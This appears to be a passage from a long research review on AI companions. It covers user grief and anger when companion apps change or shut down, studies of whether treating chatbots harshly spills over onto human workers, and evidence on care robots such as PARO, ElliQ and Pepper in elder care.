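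These accounts partly support the idea of identity discontinuity, since a companion with the right name and history could still seem like a stranger. But shared memories mattered a great deal to these users, perhaps more than research on human identity would suggest. A user who has moved a companion to another app must recognize it mainly by its words, whereas someone who meets an old friend with memory loss can still see the same face.

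Some users blamed the rules, but one Doubao user pointed out that other companion apps were still open and suspected ByteDance of steering people toward Maoxiang, which it also owns. Another replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and a different purpose. The study can't establish who was right about the company's motives. Some users objected to restrictions that treated adults and minors alike, and one said that identity checks or a reasonable fee would have been acceptable if established relationships could continue.

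Doubao users also shared export tools and instructions and helped one another sort old chats. But they began to expect loyalty of themselves too. Some called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors, and users argued over whether moving a companion saved it or betrayed the original. Others called for bad reviews of Maoxiang to put pressure on ByteDance. Maoxiang users protested that this would endanger companions and creators that had nothing to do with Doubao's decision.

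The study shows the range of reactions but not how common each one was. People who deleted the app without much feeling had little reason to post. The sample is also thinnest for the period after the withdrawal, because 14 of the 34 posts selected from that period had disappeared. Data collection ended two months before Doubao's final deadline for saving chats.

### Grief, anger and lasting harm

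Grief has the most evidence behind it. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' surveys, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favorite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favorite app as their Replika, but to mourn the app less, so mourning seems to be more than annoyance at losing a good product. These were predictions, and the researchers recruited through Replika's official channels, where attached users gather. A child who lost a nanny might grieve similarly, but the nanny could choose to leave and could say goodbye. A nanny like Dora Holtom could also warn the child beforehand that she wouldn't stay forever.

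Anger at the company is also well documented. After Replika's update, posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. A customer who has just paid about $70 for a year's subscription can be furious without grieving. Many users probably felt both anger and grief, since Luka had changed something they had paid for and loved.

Harm to mental health is harder to establish. Replika forum posts containing terms that suggest mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still less than 1% of posts after the update. Do and colleagues looked for such signs in 19 of their cases, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They estimated how far the language departed from its earlier trend, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes.

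On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterward. The estimate for suicidal thoughts was uncertain enough to include no change. The immediate rise in suicidal and lonely language was larger when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a model or a form of intimacy. Stress began to ease within the two weeks.

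These figures describe forums rather than individual users. When a forum becomes four times as busy, as Replika's did, distressed people may simply make up a larger share of those posting. The software may also misclassify posts mourning a companion's "death" as suicidal.

None of these studies measured lasting harm. Measuring it would require surveying users before an announced shutdown and following them for perhaps a year, along with users of a similar app that stayed open. Some users might benefit from losing a companion. People in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI, but they had mostly used it for work and knew they would get it back.

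### Notice, exports and gradual endings

Companies could make endings easier, but *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. The simplest remedy is notice, yet users had no adequate notice in 20 of Do and colleagues' 30 cases. A useful notice states what will change, when, and whether the change is permanent. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended than when it stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached.

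Exports let people keep their conversations. Inflection offered them to users of its chatbot Pi when it shifted its focus to business customers. Yuan and colleagues recommend that an export identify anything missing, and that an app receiving it explain what it can't reproduce. Otherwise, users may expect the new app to restore their old companion when it has only the companion's records.

A companion that runs offline can keep working after the company closes, but setting one up takes money and skill. When someone on RedNote recommended rebuilding a companion locally, another user replied that they didn't have a computer. Some homemade companions still rely on a company's model over the internet, so the company can cut them off too. Companies also need to plan an offline version in advance, because a company that has run out of money will probably struggle to build one.

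A company could also end a companion gradually. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' paper on OpenAI's community forum, lists "sunset modes", farewells and help moving toward other activities and relationships. It warns against repeatedly trying to bring back an earlier version of a chatbot.

The main objection to some of these remedies is that they may prolong dependence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both vulnerability to shutdowns and the absence of natural endpoints as potentially harmful traits. A companion that runs offline forever solves the first problem but makes the second worse. Some Chinese users kept their old accounts in the hope that their companions would return, which left them with neither a companion nor a definite ending. If a company has withdrawn a companion from a teenager for safety reasons, restoring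 it could undo the protection. Even a farewell could become another way to keep a user from leaving, given how some apps already respond to goodbyes.

The objection is much weaker against advance notice and readable exports, which let someone say goodbye and keep a record without continuing the relationship. It is strongest against offline copies and the option to restore an old version, but sudden removal isn't a treatment for dependence, and an adult may have good reasons to keep a companion that helps. Researchers could compare users who receive a working copy with users who receive only their chats and a closing date, and see which group is lonelier or more dependent a year later.

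## Whether contact with devoted machines changes how people treat workers

A companion's devotion may also affect people who never use the companion. Suppose the man who insulted his companion at half past one employs a nanny for his daughter. The next morning the nanny arrives ten minutes late because her bus broke down, and he can either snap at her or ask whether she is all right. If his nights with the companion change how he responds, that is spillover, which means that contact with a machine changes how someone treats people.

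Four hypotheses make different predictions about how a man who insults his companion app will treat his family's nanny. On the practice hypothesis, habits formed with a machine carry over to people. He is used to insulting something that answers kindly, so he is more likely to snap at the nanny. The dehumanization hypothesis concerns how he sees people. Dehumanizing someone means attributing less mind, feeling or individuality to them than one normally would. A machine that seems to have feelings could blur the line between machines and people, so that he takes the nanny's feelings less seriously. On the relief hypothesis, he has already taken out on the app the anger he would otherwise have directed at the nanny, so he greets her calmly. On the separation hypothesis, he sees the app as software and the nanny as a person, so using the app doesn't change how he treats her.

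| Hypothesis | Users who insult their companion | Users who are courteous to it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Treat workers worse | Treat workers better |
| Dehumanization | Treat workers worse | Treat workers worse |
| Relief | Treat workers better | No change |
| Separation | No change | No change |

The practice and dehumanization hypotheses predict the same thing about rude users, so the best way to test one against the other is to study courteous users. More than one hypothesis may be true. If some users become harsher and others calmer, the average could show no change.

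### The carry-over theory

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) makes the fullest case that talking to chatbots is practice for dealing with people. It is a theoretical paper by Guingrich and Graziano, who also ran the Replika trial. Their argument starts from schemas, the mental models that people use to understand others. A woman knows that insults hurt her, assumes that they would hurt a colleague, and holds back. If a chatbot seems conscious, she applies much the same model to it, and what she learns with the chatbot can then affect how she treats the colleague.

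The theory doesn't require the chatbot to be conscious, only that people respond as if it were, perhaps without realizing it. Guingrich and Graziano cite a survey of 469 people, who often explained a humanlike machine's behavior by what it thought or believed. But these explanations didn't predict whether they said the machine had a mind.

Their example of practice involves scripted devotion, though they don't use the term. An angry user insults a companion AI, and it answers only positively or neutrally. Since nothing bad happens, the user does it again and eventually lashes out at people too. Practice can also be good for people. Someone who feels safe enough to share feelings with a chatbot may become more open with friends.

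Some of the evidence comes from a study of 18 families who used a voice assistant at home for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers interviewed the families and analyzed recordings of what they said to the device. They concluded that the aggressive tone children used when giving it loud commands often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said that a son who felt ignored would start shouting: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." The parent may be right, but children without voice assistants also shout at their parents, and the study had no comparison group of such families.

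An experiment with 184 people gives the theory more mixed support. Participants played a video game with a partner and then chose how generously to treat a stranger in an exchange of game credits. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a computer, but one of the experimenters' assistants always controlled it. People who thought a person had helped them were more generous to the stranger, while those who thought a computer had helped them expected less in return from the stranger and gave less.

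A helpful computer therefore did not make people kinder to the next person they met. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the supposed computer player seemed too unlike a human, and that people might think of a modern chatbot more as they think of a human. If so, the theory could still hold, but the experiment is better evidence that kindness spreads from people than that it spreads from machines.

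### Politeness to voice assistants

Voice assistants offer an easier test, because millions of people order them around every day without saying "please". Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. The researchers found little reason to think that ordering Siri or Alexa around makes adults ruder. According to BYU Marriott, Gaskin's business school, they had expected people's treatment of assistants to affect their dealings with others.

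The researchers attributed this result to adults not thinking of the assistants as enough like people, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019). That explanation is compatible with the carry-over theory, but it limits how far the result applies to companion AI, whose users often do think of it as a person. The study was also a survey with no experimental groups, so it can't easily separate the assistant's effect from the user's character, since somebody who is polite to everyone will be polite to Siri as well. The research was preliminary and covered only college students, the Tribune reports. The researchers wondered whether children, who are less able to tell a device from a person, would respond differently.

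In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker, Wang and colleagues tested children from 22 Seattle-area families directly. They taught the children that saying "bungo" would make a slow-talking digital agent speed up. The children then talked with a parent and with a researcher, who both sometimes slowed their speech. If the habit had carried over automatically, the children should have said "bungo" to anyone who spoke slowly.

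Children rarely used the word with the researcher and often waited patiently for the end of the sentence, according to the University of Washington (2021). The Loh Down on Science, a radio program, reports that 18% said it to a stranger, which would be four children if each family brought one. Children said it to their parents as a joke. Hiniker told GeekWire that children saw the conversation with a parent as a chance to bond and play, and were socially cautious with a stranger. She also said that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtler ways.

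This result favors separation, at least with strangers. Guingrich and Graziano nevertheless cite the study among their evidence that an aggressive tone carries over from assistants to people. It is weak evidence for that claim, because the children learned a harmless nonsense word and adjusted its use to the listener. However, they learned "bungo" in minutes, so the study may not show what happens when a child shouts at a speaker for years.

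The study also leaves out listeners like nannies, who matter most here and are neither parents nor strangers. A child knows a nanny well enough to play with her but may also have learned, as Robert Graves did, to look down on her. Children who adjust their manners to the listener could be polite to a visiting researcher and rude to someone the household treats as an inferior.

People seem to take less care with machines than with one another. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 participants in which politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than over one with a person. A humanlike avatar slowed the decline. In an experiment with only 25 university students, people were more polite to ChatGPT, and thought it more conscious, when they spoke to it than when they typed. Another study found that assistants could make users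 more polite by gracefully correcting them, though users who felt morally judged sometimes resisted.

All of these results concern manners toward the machine, so they matter for workers only if users carry those manners over to people. If they do, a more humanlike companion would encourage better manners, but users would be more likely to repeat any remaining rudeness with people.

### Supervisors who blamed ChatGPT

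*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) comes closer to the treatment of workers. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 200 employed Americans who supervised other people. The participants imagined working for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and used GPT-4o to draft a public statement. They then asked it twice to improve the draft. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to express anger, tell the model it should be ashamed, tell it to be proud of its work, or stay neutral when making these requests. In a second task, participants used their assigned tone to discuss with the model whether the company should warn its customers.

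Afterwards, each participant had five minutes to answer an email from a subordinate called Jamie, who admitted forgetting a testing step before a product went on sale. The instructions were to reply authentically and without AI. Two raters who didn't know which group each writer was in scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Rating of the email to Jamie | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
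|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The difference in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations if the groups were of similar size, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But it is a difference between those two groups, not between either group and people who had stayed neutral. The neutral group's average appears only in a graph, and the text reports no significant difference between it and either of the others. Blaming ChatGPT may have made supervisors harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. The practice explanation predicts both effects, but only the first would give Jamie a reason to worry. The text also reports no spillover from anger, although the practice explanation predicts some.

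The exclusions are another weakness. Two people failed an attention check, and the researchers excluded 64 more from the analysis of ChatGPT's answers because they hadn't asked it for the required kind of statement. That analysis covered 131 people. The analysis of emails covered 151, so at least 20 of them weren't in the other analysis. The researchers also discarded 19 emails containing the word "oblivious", which they had hidden in the instructions in white type to catch anyone who pasted the instructions into a chatbot. Removing those 19 people and the two who failed the attention check from the original 200 leaves 179. That is 28 more than the email analysis covered, and the researchers don't explain the difference. If one group lost more people than another, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

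Even if the difference is real, it may have a cause other than practicing on something humanlike. Participants had just spent several minutes writing blaming phrases, as instructed, when they had to write to someone who had made a mistake. Writing the same phrases in a diary might have had the same effect, which researchers could test by adding a group that writes angry notes to nobody. ChatGPT's answers also improved more, on average, for the people who praised it, so those people may have been in a better mood.

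The study shows that a supervisor's tone toward a subordinate can differ depending on how the supervisor used a chatbot minutes earlier, but it can't establish whether someone who insults an AI companion every night for a year writes harsher emails at work.

### Whether machines absorb anger

If the relief hypothesis were right, an endlessly tolerant companion could protect workers. Guingrich and Graziano discuss a proposal for "cathartic objects", which would react when people took out their anger on them. One prototype is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and shakes harder with each new tool until all the tools fall out. The designer also proposed a humanlike robotic bust that would react as if in pain when people threw knives at it.

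Guingrich and Graziano doubt that people can work off aggression on a chatbot, because research on catharsis suggests that acting out aggression doesn't reduce it and can increase it. In one study they cite, writing to the person who had caused the anger worked better than just writing the feelings down, but neither got rid of the anger. From this research they conclude that bullying a chatbot would only make people more aggressive toward others. The studies they describe don't establish this, because they didn't have people bully a chatbot and then measure how they treated someone else.

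Calming someone down is also different from giving them another target. A man who shouts at an app at night may be just as angry afterwards, but he hasn't shouted at his wife or a night nurse. Research on catharsis counts against the idea that he will be calmer when the nanny arrives in the morning, but it is less relevant to whether the app spared someone during the night. A user who talks through a bad day with a companion without abusing it isn't acting out aggression at all.

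Guingrich and Graziano cite another finding that could support relief. People had fewer negative emotions and less desire for revenge after dealing with an artificial agent than after dealing with a person. If this holds, moving a contentious task such as disputing a bill from a call center worker to a machine could reduce customers' anger. The worker would benefit from not having to take the call, even if the customer had not become more polite.

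### How an emotional machine could lower people's perceived humanity

The most extensive experiments on spillover to workers test for dehumanization. In *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), Kim and McGill propose that the more emotional ability people see in a machine, the less humanity they see in other people. Their explanation depends on two ways an example can change someone's opinion of a whole category.

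In assimilation, people include the example in the category, and their opinion of the category moves toward it. After thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, for instance, people trust politicians in general less. In a contrast effect, the example is too extreme to include, so people compare against it and their opinion moves away from it. People who compare themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan judge themselves less athletic than they otherwise would.

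Kim and McGill argue that a machine with apparent feelings seems human enough to influence people's idea of a human being. But people still attribute less mind to the machine than to a person, so including it lowers the average amount of mind they attribute to humans. Seeing the machine as more human can therefore lead someone to see people as less human.

*AI-induced dehumanization* reports five main experiments and three supplementary ones that tested this. The table gives the results of the main experiments and one supplementary experiment from the paper's appendix. Scores range from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean harsher treatment or more dehumanization.

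| Experiment | More emotional machine | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (195 people) | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions | 3.04 against 2.64 |
| Supplementary Study A (202) | Exercise mirror that encourages its user | Mirror that measures posture | Support for harsh working conditions | 2.89 against 2.46 |
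| Study 2 (451 in all), ordinary robot | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization of people in general | 3.32 against 2.99 |
| Study 2, robot with superhuman vision | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization of people in general | 2.83 against 3.16 |
| Study 3 (651) | Virtual therapy program | Program that summarizes surveys | Dehumanization of people in general | 3.12 against 2.86 |
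| Study 4 (280) | Article on AI's emotional abilities | Article on AI's emotional limits | Choice of an Amazon gift card | 65% against 52% |
| Study 5 (331) | Assistant that responds to customers' feelings | Assistant that summarizes customers' information | Donation to staff mental health | 37% against 50% |

In Study 1, participants watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, and read that it was designed for search and rescue. They then judged three proposals: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse workers wear wristbands that tracked their every movement. Participants who had seen the robot dance were more favorable than those who had not, by 0.38 standard deviations. Both groups averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the dancing weakened opposition to the proposals but did not produce overall support. The difference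 was clear for the shakes and capsules but could have been chance for the wristbands.

Kim and McGill considered whether the dancing robot had made people feel threatened, which might have made them want power over others. The robot hadn't increased their desire for power or worsened their general attitude to humanity. Statistically, the degree to which people attributed a mind to the robot accounted for part of the effect. But participants rated the robot's mind after judging the proposals, so this is only weak evidence that their perception of its mind influenced their judgments.

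Study 2 is the best evidence for the explanation itself. Half the participants also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Among them, the dancing robot led to less dehumanization than the one doing parkour. A contrast effect predicts this reversal, because a robot with X-ray vision is too unlike a person to be grouped with humans and change how people see them. If people had dehumanized others because humans seemed feeble next to machines, the superhuman robot should have increased dehumanization.

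In Study 3, Kim and McGill tested whether any impressive ability would have the same effect. Besides the therapy and survey programs, they described a medical program that could make complex diagnoses but didn't respond to emotion. People who read about it scored 2.92 on dehumanization, hardly above the 2.86 for the survey program. They credited it with more ability to think and act than the survey program, but not with more feeling. Those who read about the therapy program scored 3.12, which differed from both other scores, so apparent emotion seems to matter more than intelligence.

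### Gift cards and donations

Studies 4 and 5 measured choices with real money at stake. In Study 4, participants read an article about either AI's emotional abilities or its limits, then rated machines and people on a scale from 0 (a pure object) to 100 (a fully developed human). After the article on emotional abilities, AI scored 41 and an ordinary person scored 78. After the article on limits, the scores were 27 and 83. The gap was about 20 points smaller after the article on emotional abilities, with roughly 14 points due to higher ratings of AI and only 6 to lower ratings of people.

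Participants then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between $25 gift cards from Amazon and Costco as their prize in a draw. Those who had read a glowing article about AI chose Amazon more often, which Kim and McGill interpret as indifference to the workers. The article may instead have made a technology company more attractive. The other article, on AI's limits, praised the "intrinsic human empathy and intuition" that machines lack, so it may have raised readers' opinion of people. The study had no neutral article for comparison.

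In Study 5, participants read about a customer service assistant and could keep a 25-cent bonus or donate it to a fund for the mental health of the company's customer service staff. Fewer donated when the assistant adapted its tone to customers' feelings, and that group also rated a human operator as slightly less human (84 out of 100, against 88 in the other group). But the other group's description said that customers wouldn't have to repeat themselves when they reached a human operator, which may have reminded participants of the human staff. Participants may also have assumed that an assistant able to soothe angry customers would reduce the staff's stress, and so their need for donations.

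Each of these objections applies to one experiment, and a single explanation for all the results is harder to find. Kim and McGill registered their plans for the main studies in advance, and the effects are mostly in the predicted direction across quite different machines and measures. But the effects are small, and several only just pass the usual test of statistical significance. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

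Other research suggests that people may change their idea of what makes us human instead of lowering their opinion of people. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 920 participants. When robots seemed more capable of acting on their own, participants considered that ability less important to being human. If people did the same with emotion, a companion that seemed to love them could make love seem less central to being human, without making a nanny seem less loving. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments concerned agency.

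Monti et al. (2026) note that people who humanize machines more also appear more prone to dehumanize other people. That fits Kim and McGill's results, but it is a correlation across individuals, and their personalities or social lives could explain both tendencies.

### Whether a dancing robot stands for a devoted companion

Kim and McGill's Study 1 tests whether a slightly more expressive machine affects opinions about workers, so it provides little evidence about devotion. The robot in the video, Atlas, doesn't dance for anyone in particular. It isn't available at night, doesn't forgive the viewer and has no loyalty to anyone. Kim and McGill chose dancing because people infer a mind from expressive movement, but the effect was slight. On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the robot's capacity for feeling at 1.76 when it danced and 1.45 when it did parkour.

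The exercise mirror and the therapy program are closer to a companion because both are attentive to one person. The mirror sends personal messages and encourages its user to keep going, and the therapy program responds to subtle emotions. Both produced the predicted effect, but participants only read descriptions of them. A user who has talked with a Replika every evening for a year knows it much better, has seen it forget things or repeat itself, and might put it more firmly in a category of its own.

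Devotion could even reduce assimilation. A companion answers within two seconds at any hour and never tires of its user, which no human can do. If users see this as a superhuman ability, like X-ray vision, Study 2 implies contrast, and a nanny's tiredness would make her seem more human. If they see it as exceptionally good human behavior, they may assimilate the two and wonder why she needs a break. Nobody has tested which happens, and it may depend on whether the companion is presented as sleeping, working and having moods.

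The outcomes, such as approval of a capsule dormitory for imaginary workers, also differ from mistreatment in a household, such as shouting at a woman who is holding one's child. Employers in domestic service often knew their servants well and were fond of them, and knowing a worker may protect her from a vague change in her employer's opinion of humanity. That protection may be weak, since the Clarks were fond of Ethel Phillips and still didn't know her last name.

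In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, people who found the chatbot more humanlike reported more favorable effects on their relationships, which is also the opposite of what dehumanization would predict. But these reports were participants' own impressions, and people seldom notice that they have begun to take someone less seriously. The reports also concerned family and friends rather than workers.

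### A trial with home carers

None of these studies measured how anyone treated a home carer, a nurse or a nanny. A trial could measure this with the help of home care agencies, whose carers visit several clients a week. Researchers would recruit clients who want an AI companion and can consent, then randomly assign each to one of three products for six months. The first would be a fully devoted companion. The second would be equally warm but would object to insults and stop talking at eleven. The third would be a capable assistant with little or no personality.

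The main results would come from a short form on which carers record, after each visit, whether the client thanked them, insulted them, asked them to stay past the end of their shift or called them on a day off. The last two matter because a client used to devotion might stay polite but expect more. Each carer would report on clients in all three groups without being told which product each client had. Researchers could then compare clients of the same carer, so that a carer who notices every slight wouldn't distort the result. Some carers would find out by seeing the companion in use, so the researchers should ask carers at the end to guess each client's product.

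Before the trial, researchers would also measure how easily each client lost their temper. During it, they would record how clients spoke to the product, and ask how much feeling they attributed to it and to their carer. The hypotheses would then predict different results:

- If practice matters, clients with the devoted companion should treat carers worse than clients whose companion objects to insults, mainly among those with a bad temper.
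- If dehumanization matters, clients with either companion should treat carers worse than clients with the plain assistant, even when they are courteous to the companion. They should also attribute less feeling to their carers.
- If companions absorb anger, bad-tempered clients should treat carers better when they have the devoted companion.
- If users keep the two apart, carers should report about the same treatment from all three groups.

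The comparisons would be imperfect because a companion that objects to insults might also seem to have more of a mind than one that accepts them. It could therefore increase dehumanization while reducing bad practice, so the researchers would need to measure both. They would also need several hundred clients in each group, because a trial as small as the Replika one could easily miss an effect half the size of the one in Study 1.

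Carers would be taking a risk for the research. They would need to be able to report abuse without the client or agency learning who had complained, and to leave a client without losing pay. The researchers should agree in advance to stop the trial if one group of carers began to report much more abuse than the others. A similar trial with parents and nannies would be harder to run, because a nanny usually works for one family and can't compare it with others in the study.

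## Care machines and the people who do care work

Some care workers already share their clients with machines that keep people company. In *The Automated Heart*, Hester divides care into three kinds, which help to show what these machines take over. High-touch care is physical work such as washing, lifting and dressing. High-tech care uses digital equipment, for example to monitor clients remotely. High-talk care consists of conversation, comfort and explanation.

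Most care machines for older people mainly chat with them and soothe them. The machines also remind people to take their pills and sometimes call for help. They rarely wash, lift or feed anyone, though robots for those jobs exist.

Hester cites a 2013 survey in which 86% of registered nurses said they had left some care undone on their last shift for lack of time. They most often skipped comforting patients or talking with them. A machine that talks may therefore be doing something nurses had no time for, rather than taking over something they were doing.

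### PARO, the robot seal

PARO looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn child. It moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and cries when someone strokes or speaks to it. It can't give reminders or call for help.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest randomized trial of PARO in dementia care, with 415 residents in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In ten, residents had the same sessions with PARO's robotic features switched off, so they were holding a plush toy. The other nine homes continued their usual care. The researchers filmed residents and measured how long they showed each emotion or behavior.

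The table gives the results after ten weeks. The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, and 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Outcome | PARO against the plush toy | PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not compared |
| Talking during the session | More (0.29) | Not compared |
| Showing pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) |
| Showing no emotion | No clear difference | Less (0.18) |
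| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

PARO held residents' attention better than the toy did, but the trial did not show that it made them happier or calmer than the toy did. Some of its benefit may come from having something soft to hold, or from the researcher who brought it. In the first and fifth weeks, residents with PARO showed slightly more anger than those in usual care.

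Reuters Health's *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal* reports that Australia's public medical research council paid for the trial, and that PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, lent five of the devices but had no other part in the research. Moyle told Reuters that families did not find the seal demeaning and enjoyed seeing their relatives talk to it as if it were a pet.

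The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* describes an analysis in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO, so the people staff find hardest to calm may benefit least. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared one hour of PARO a week with three in Japanese group homes. It had no group without the robot, so it can't show whether PARO is better than nothing.

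### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ, a talking device that stays in one spot on a table, starts conversations itself. It suggests activities, places video calls, reminds people to drink water and take medicine, and can record blood pressure and heart rate, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023).

New York's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to isolated older people. The state had placed about 750 of some 900 units by March 2026, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone in Washington state, got an ElliQ through a pilot program for seniors. She was wary of the device until it told her a joke about Dolly Parton, according to AJC, an Atlanta newspaper.

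The best-known result is a 95% reduction in loneliness, reported in *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023), a joint announcement by NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics. NYSOFA, the state office that runs the program, and Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, both had an interest in the program's success. The figure could mean that loneliness scores fell by 95% or that 95% of users said they felt less lonely. In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers' Quality Of Life* (2024), Intuition Robotics asked what the figure meant and answered that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week. But people can use a device often without becoming less lonely.

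It's also unclear how many people the figure covers. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) described a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers and referred to unpublished data. The following month, Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 people had received a device, out of 834 planned. According to Small's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (2026), the 95% applies to people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days. If 40 of 100 recipients unplugged it in the first month, a result for the other 60 would leave out those it had helped least.

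The health benefits are equally uncertain. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* describes a user in Harlem who reported fewer emergency-room visits, less anxiety and better sleep. She may be right about all three, but people often accept help when they are at their worst, and many would have improved without it. A trial with a comparison group could separate the device's effect from that recovery. The company's and the state's figures show that some older people use ElliQ a great deal, but the figures are poor evidence of how much it reduces loneliness.

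### Hyodol, the grandchild doll

Hyodol is a soft talking doll from South Korea in the shape of a small child. Its name includes *hyo*, the Korean word for the devotion that children owe their parents, and the doll addresses its owner as a grandparent. Local governments give the dolls to older people who live alone. The doll chats, responds to a pat on the head, and reminds its owner about meals and medicine. If its sensor detects no movement for a long time, the system alerts a care worker.

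The Hyodol doll imitates a grandchild's devotion rather than a servant's, and some owners respond by dressing it and putting it to bed. A lonely person may enjoy having someone to look after again. The doll's alerts depend on paid staff, however, because a social worker has to phone or visit to find out whether the owner has collapsed or left the doll in a cupboard.

Reports of lower depression among Hyodol users come mainly from the company, local governments and before-and-after comparisons. Welfare programs often provide the dolls, so users may also be getting more calls and visits from people. There appears to be no randomized trial of Hyodol as large as the PARO trial.

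### What robots did to the work in one Japanese home

The anthropologist James Wright studied how care robots affect staff. He spent seven months in a publicly funded Japanese care home that he calls Sakura, and wrote about it in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The home had about 60 residents, most of them women with dementia, and about 25 staff. It tried three robots for about six weeks each: a lifting machine called Hug, PARO, and Pepper, a child-sized humanoid that led exercise classes.

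Hug looked the most useful, because staff lifted residents by hand and more than 80% of staff reported back pain. Yet they rejected it, perhaps more firmly than the other two. In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told Danely that staff wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move an old person "like a piece of luggage". Some residents also found Hug uncomfortable, and staff had to fetch it for every lift and put it away afterwards so that nobody tripped over it.

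PARO was popular at first, but Wright describes problems after a few days in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. One man found the zip underneath and kept trying to take off the seal's skin. A woman took PARO to her room, put it to bed and talked to it, often in tears, and eventually refused to eat or sleep without it. Staff began limiting residents' time with the seal and watching them while they had it. Quite often they just put it out of reach.

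Pepper was short, and its voice was too high for many residents to hear, so few of them followed the exercises until a staff member stood next to the robot, copied its movements and repeated its words. Wright takes this as the clearest case of deskilling, in which a job comes to need less skill than before. Leading the class had required staff to talk with residents and respond to them, but when Pepper led it, they imitated the robot instead.

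Staff had to move, clean, charge or reboot all three robots. Wright says even a few minutes of this an hour mattered, because staff were already running between calls and the time came out of their conversations with residents. The home's director eventually decided that none of the robots had saved enough work. According to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the staff objected more than the residents did, since some residents didn't mind the machines and others welcomed them.

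The staff weren't hostile to technology in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. They valued the slow personal contact, and many said it was one reason they liked their badly paid work. The nannies in Los Angeles who wanted employers to talk with them were similarly attached to the human side of the job.

One home can show how robots create work, but not how often they do. The robots there were also used before language models could hold a conversation, and better ones might need less help. Pepper has continued to need an assistant, though. *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (Gulf Today, 2026) describes a visit to a Japanese care home where Pepper, which its maker has discontinued, was still leading exercises beside a human handler making the same movements.

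### Whether machines relieve carers

Wright's findings count against the hope that machines will free carers to spend more time with people. The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), which found that robots made it easier for Japanese nursing homes to keep their staff. The study covered 857 homes, about a quarter of which used some kind of robot in 2017.

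A simple comparison of homes with and without robots could mislead, because well-run homes may both buy robots and keep their workers. The researchers therefore used the fact that some prefectures had planned to subsidize many more robots per home than others. If those plans were unrelated to local staffing, they gave some homes a better chance of getting robots roughly at random. The researchers estimated that adopting robots lowered by 26 percentage points the chance that a manager called retention a problem, and raised the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%.

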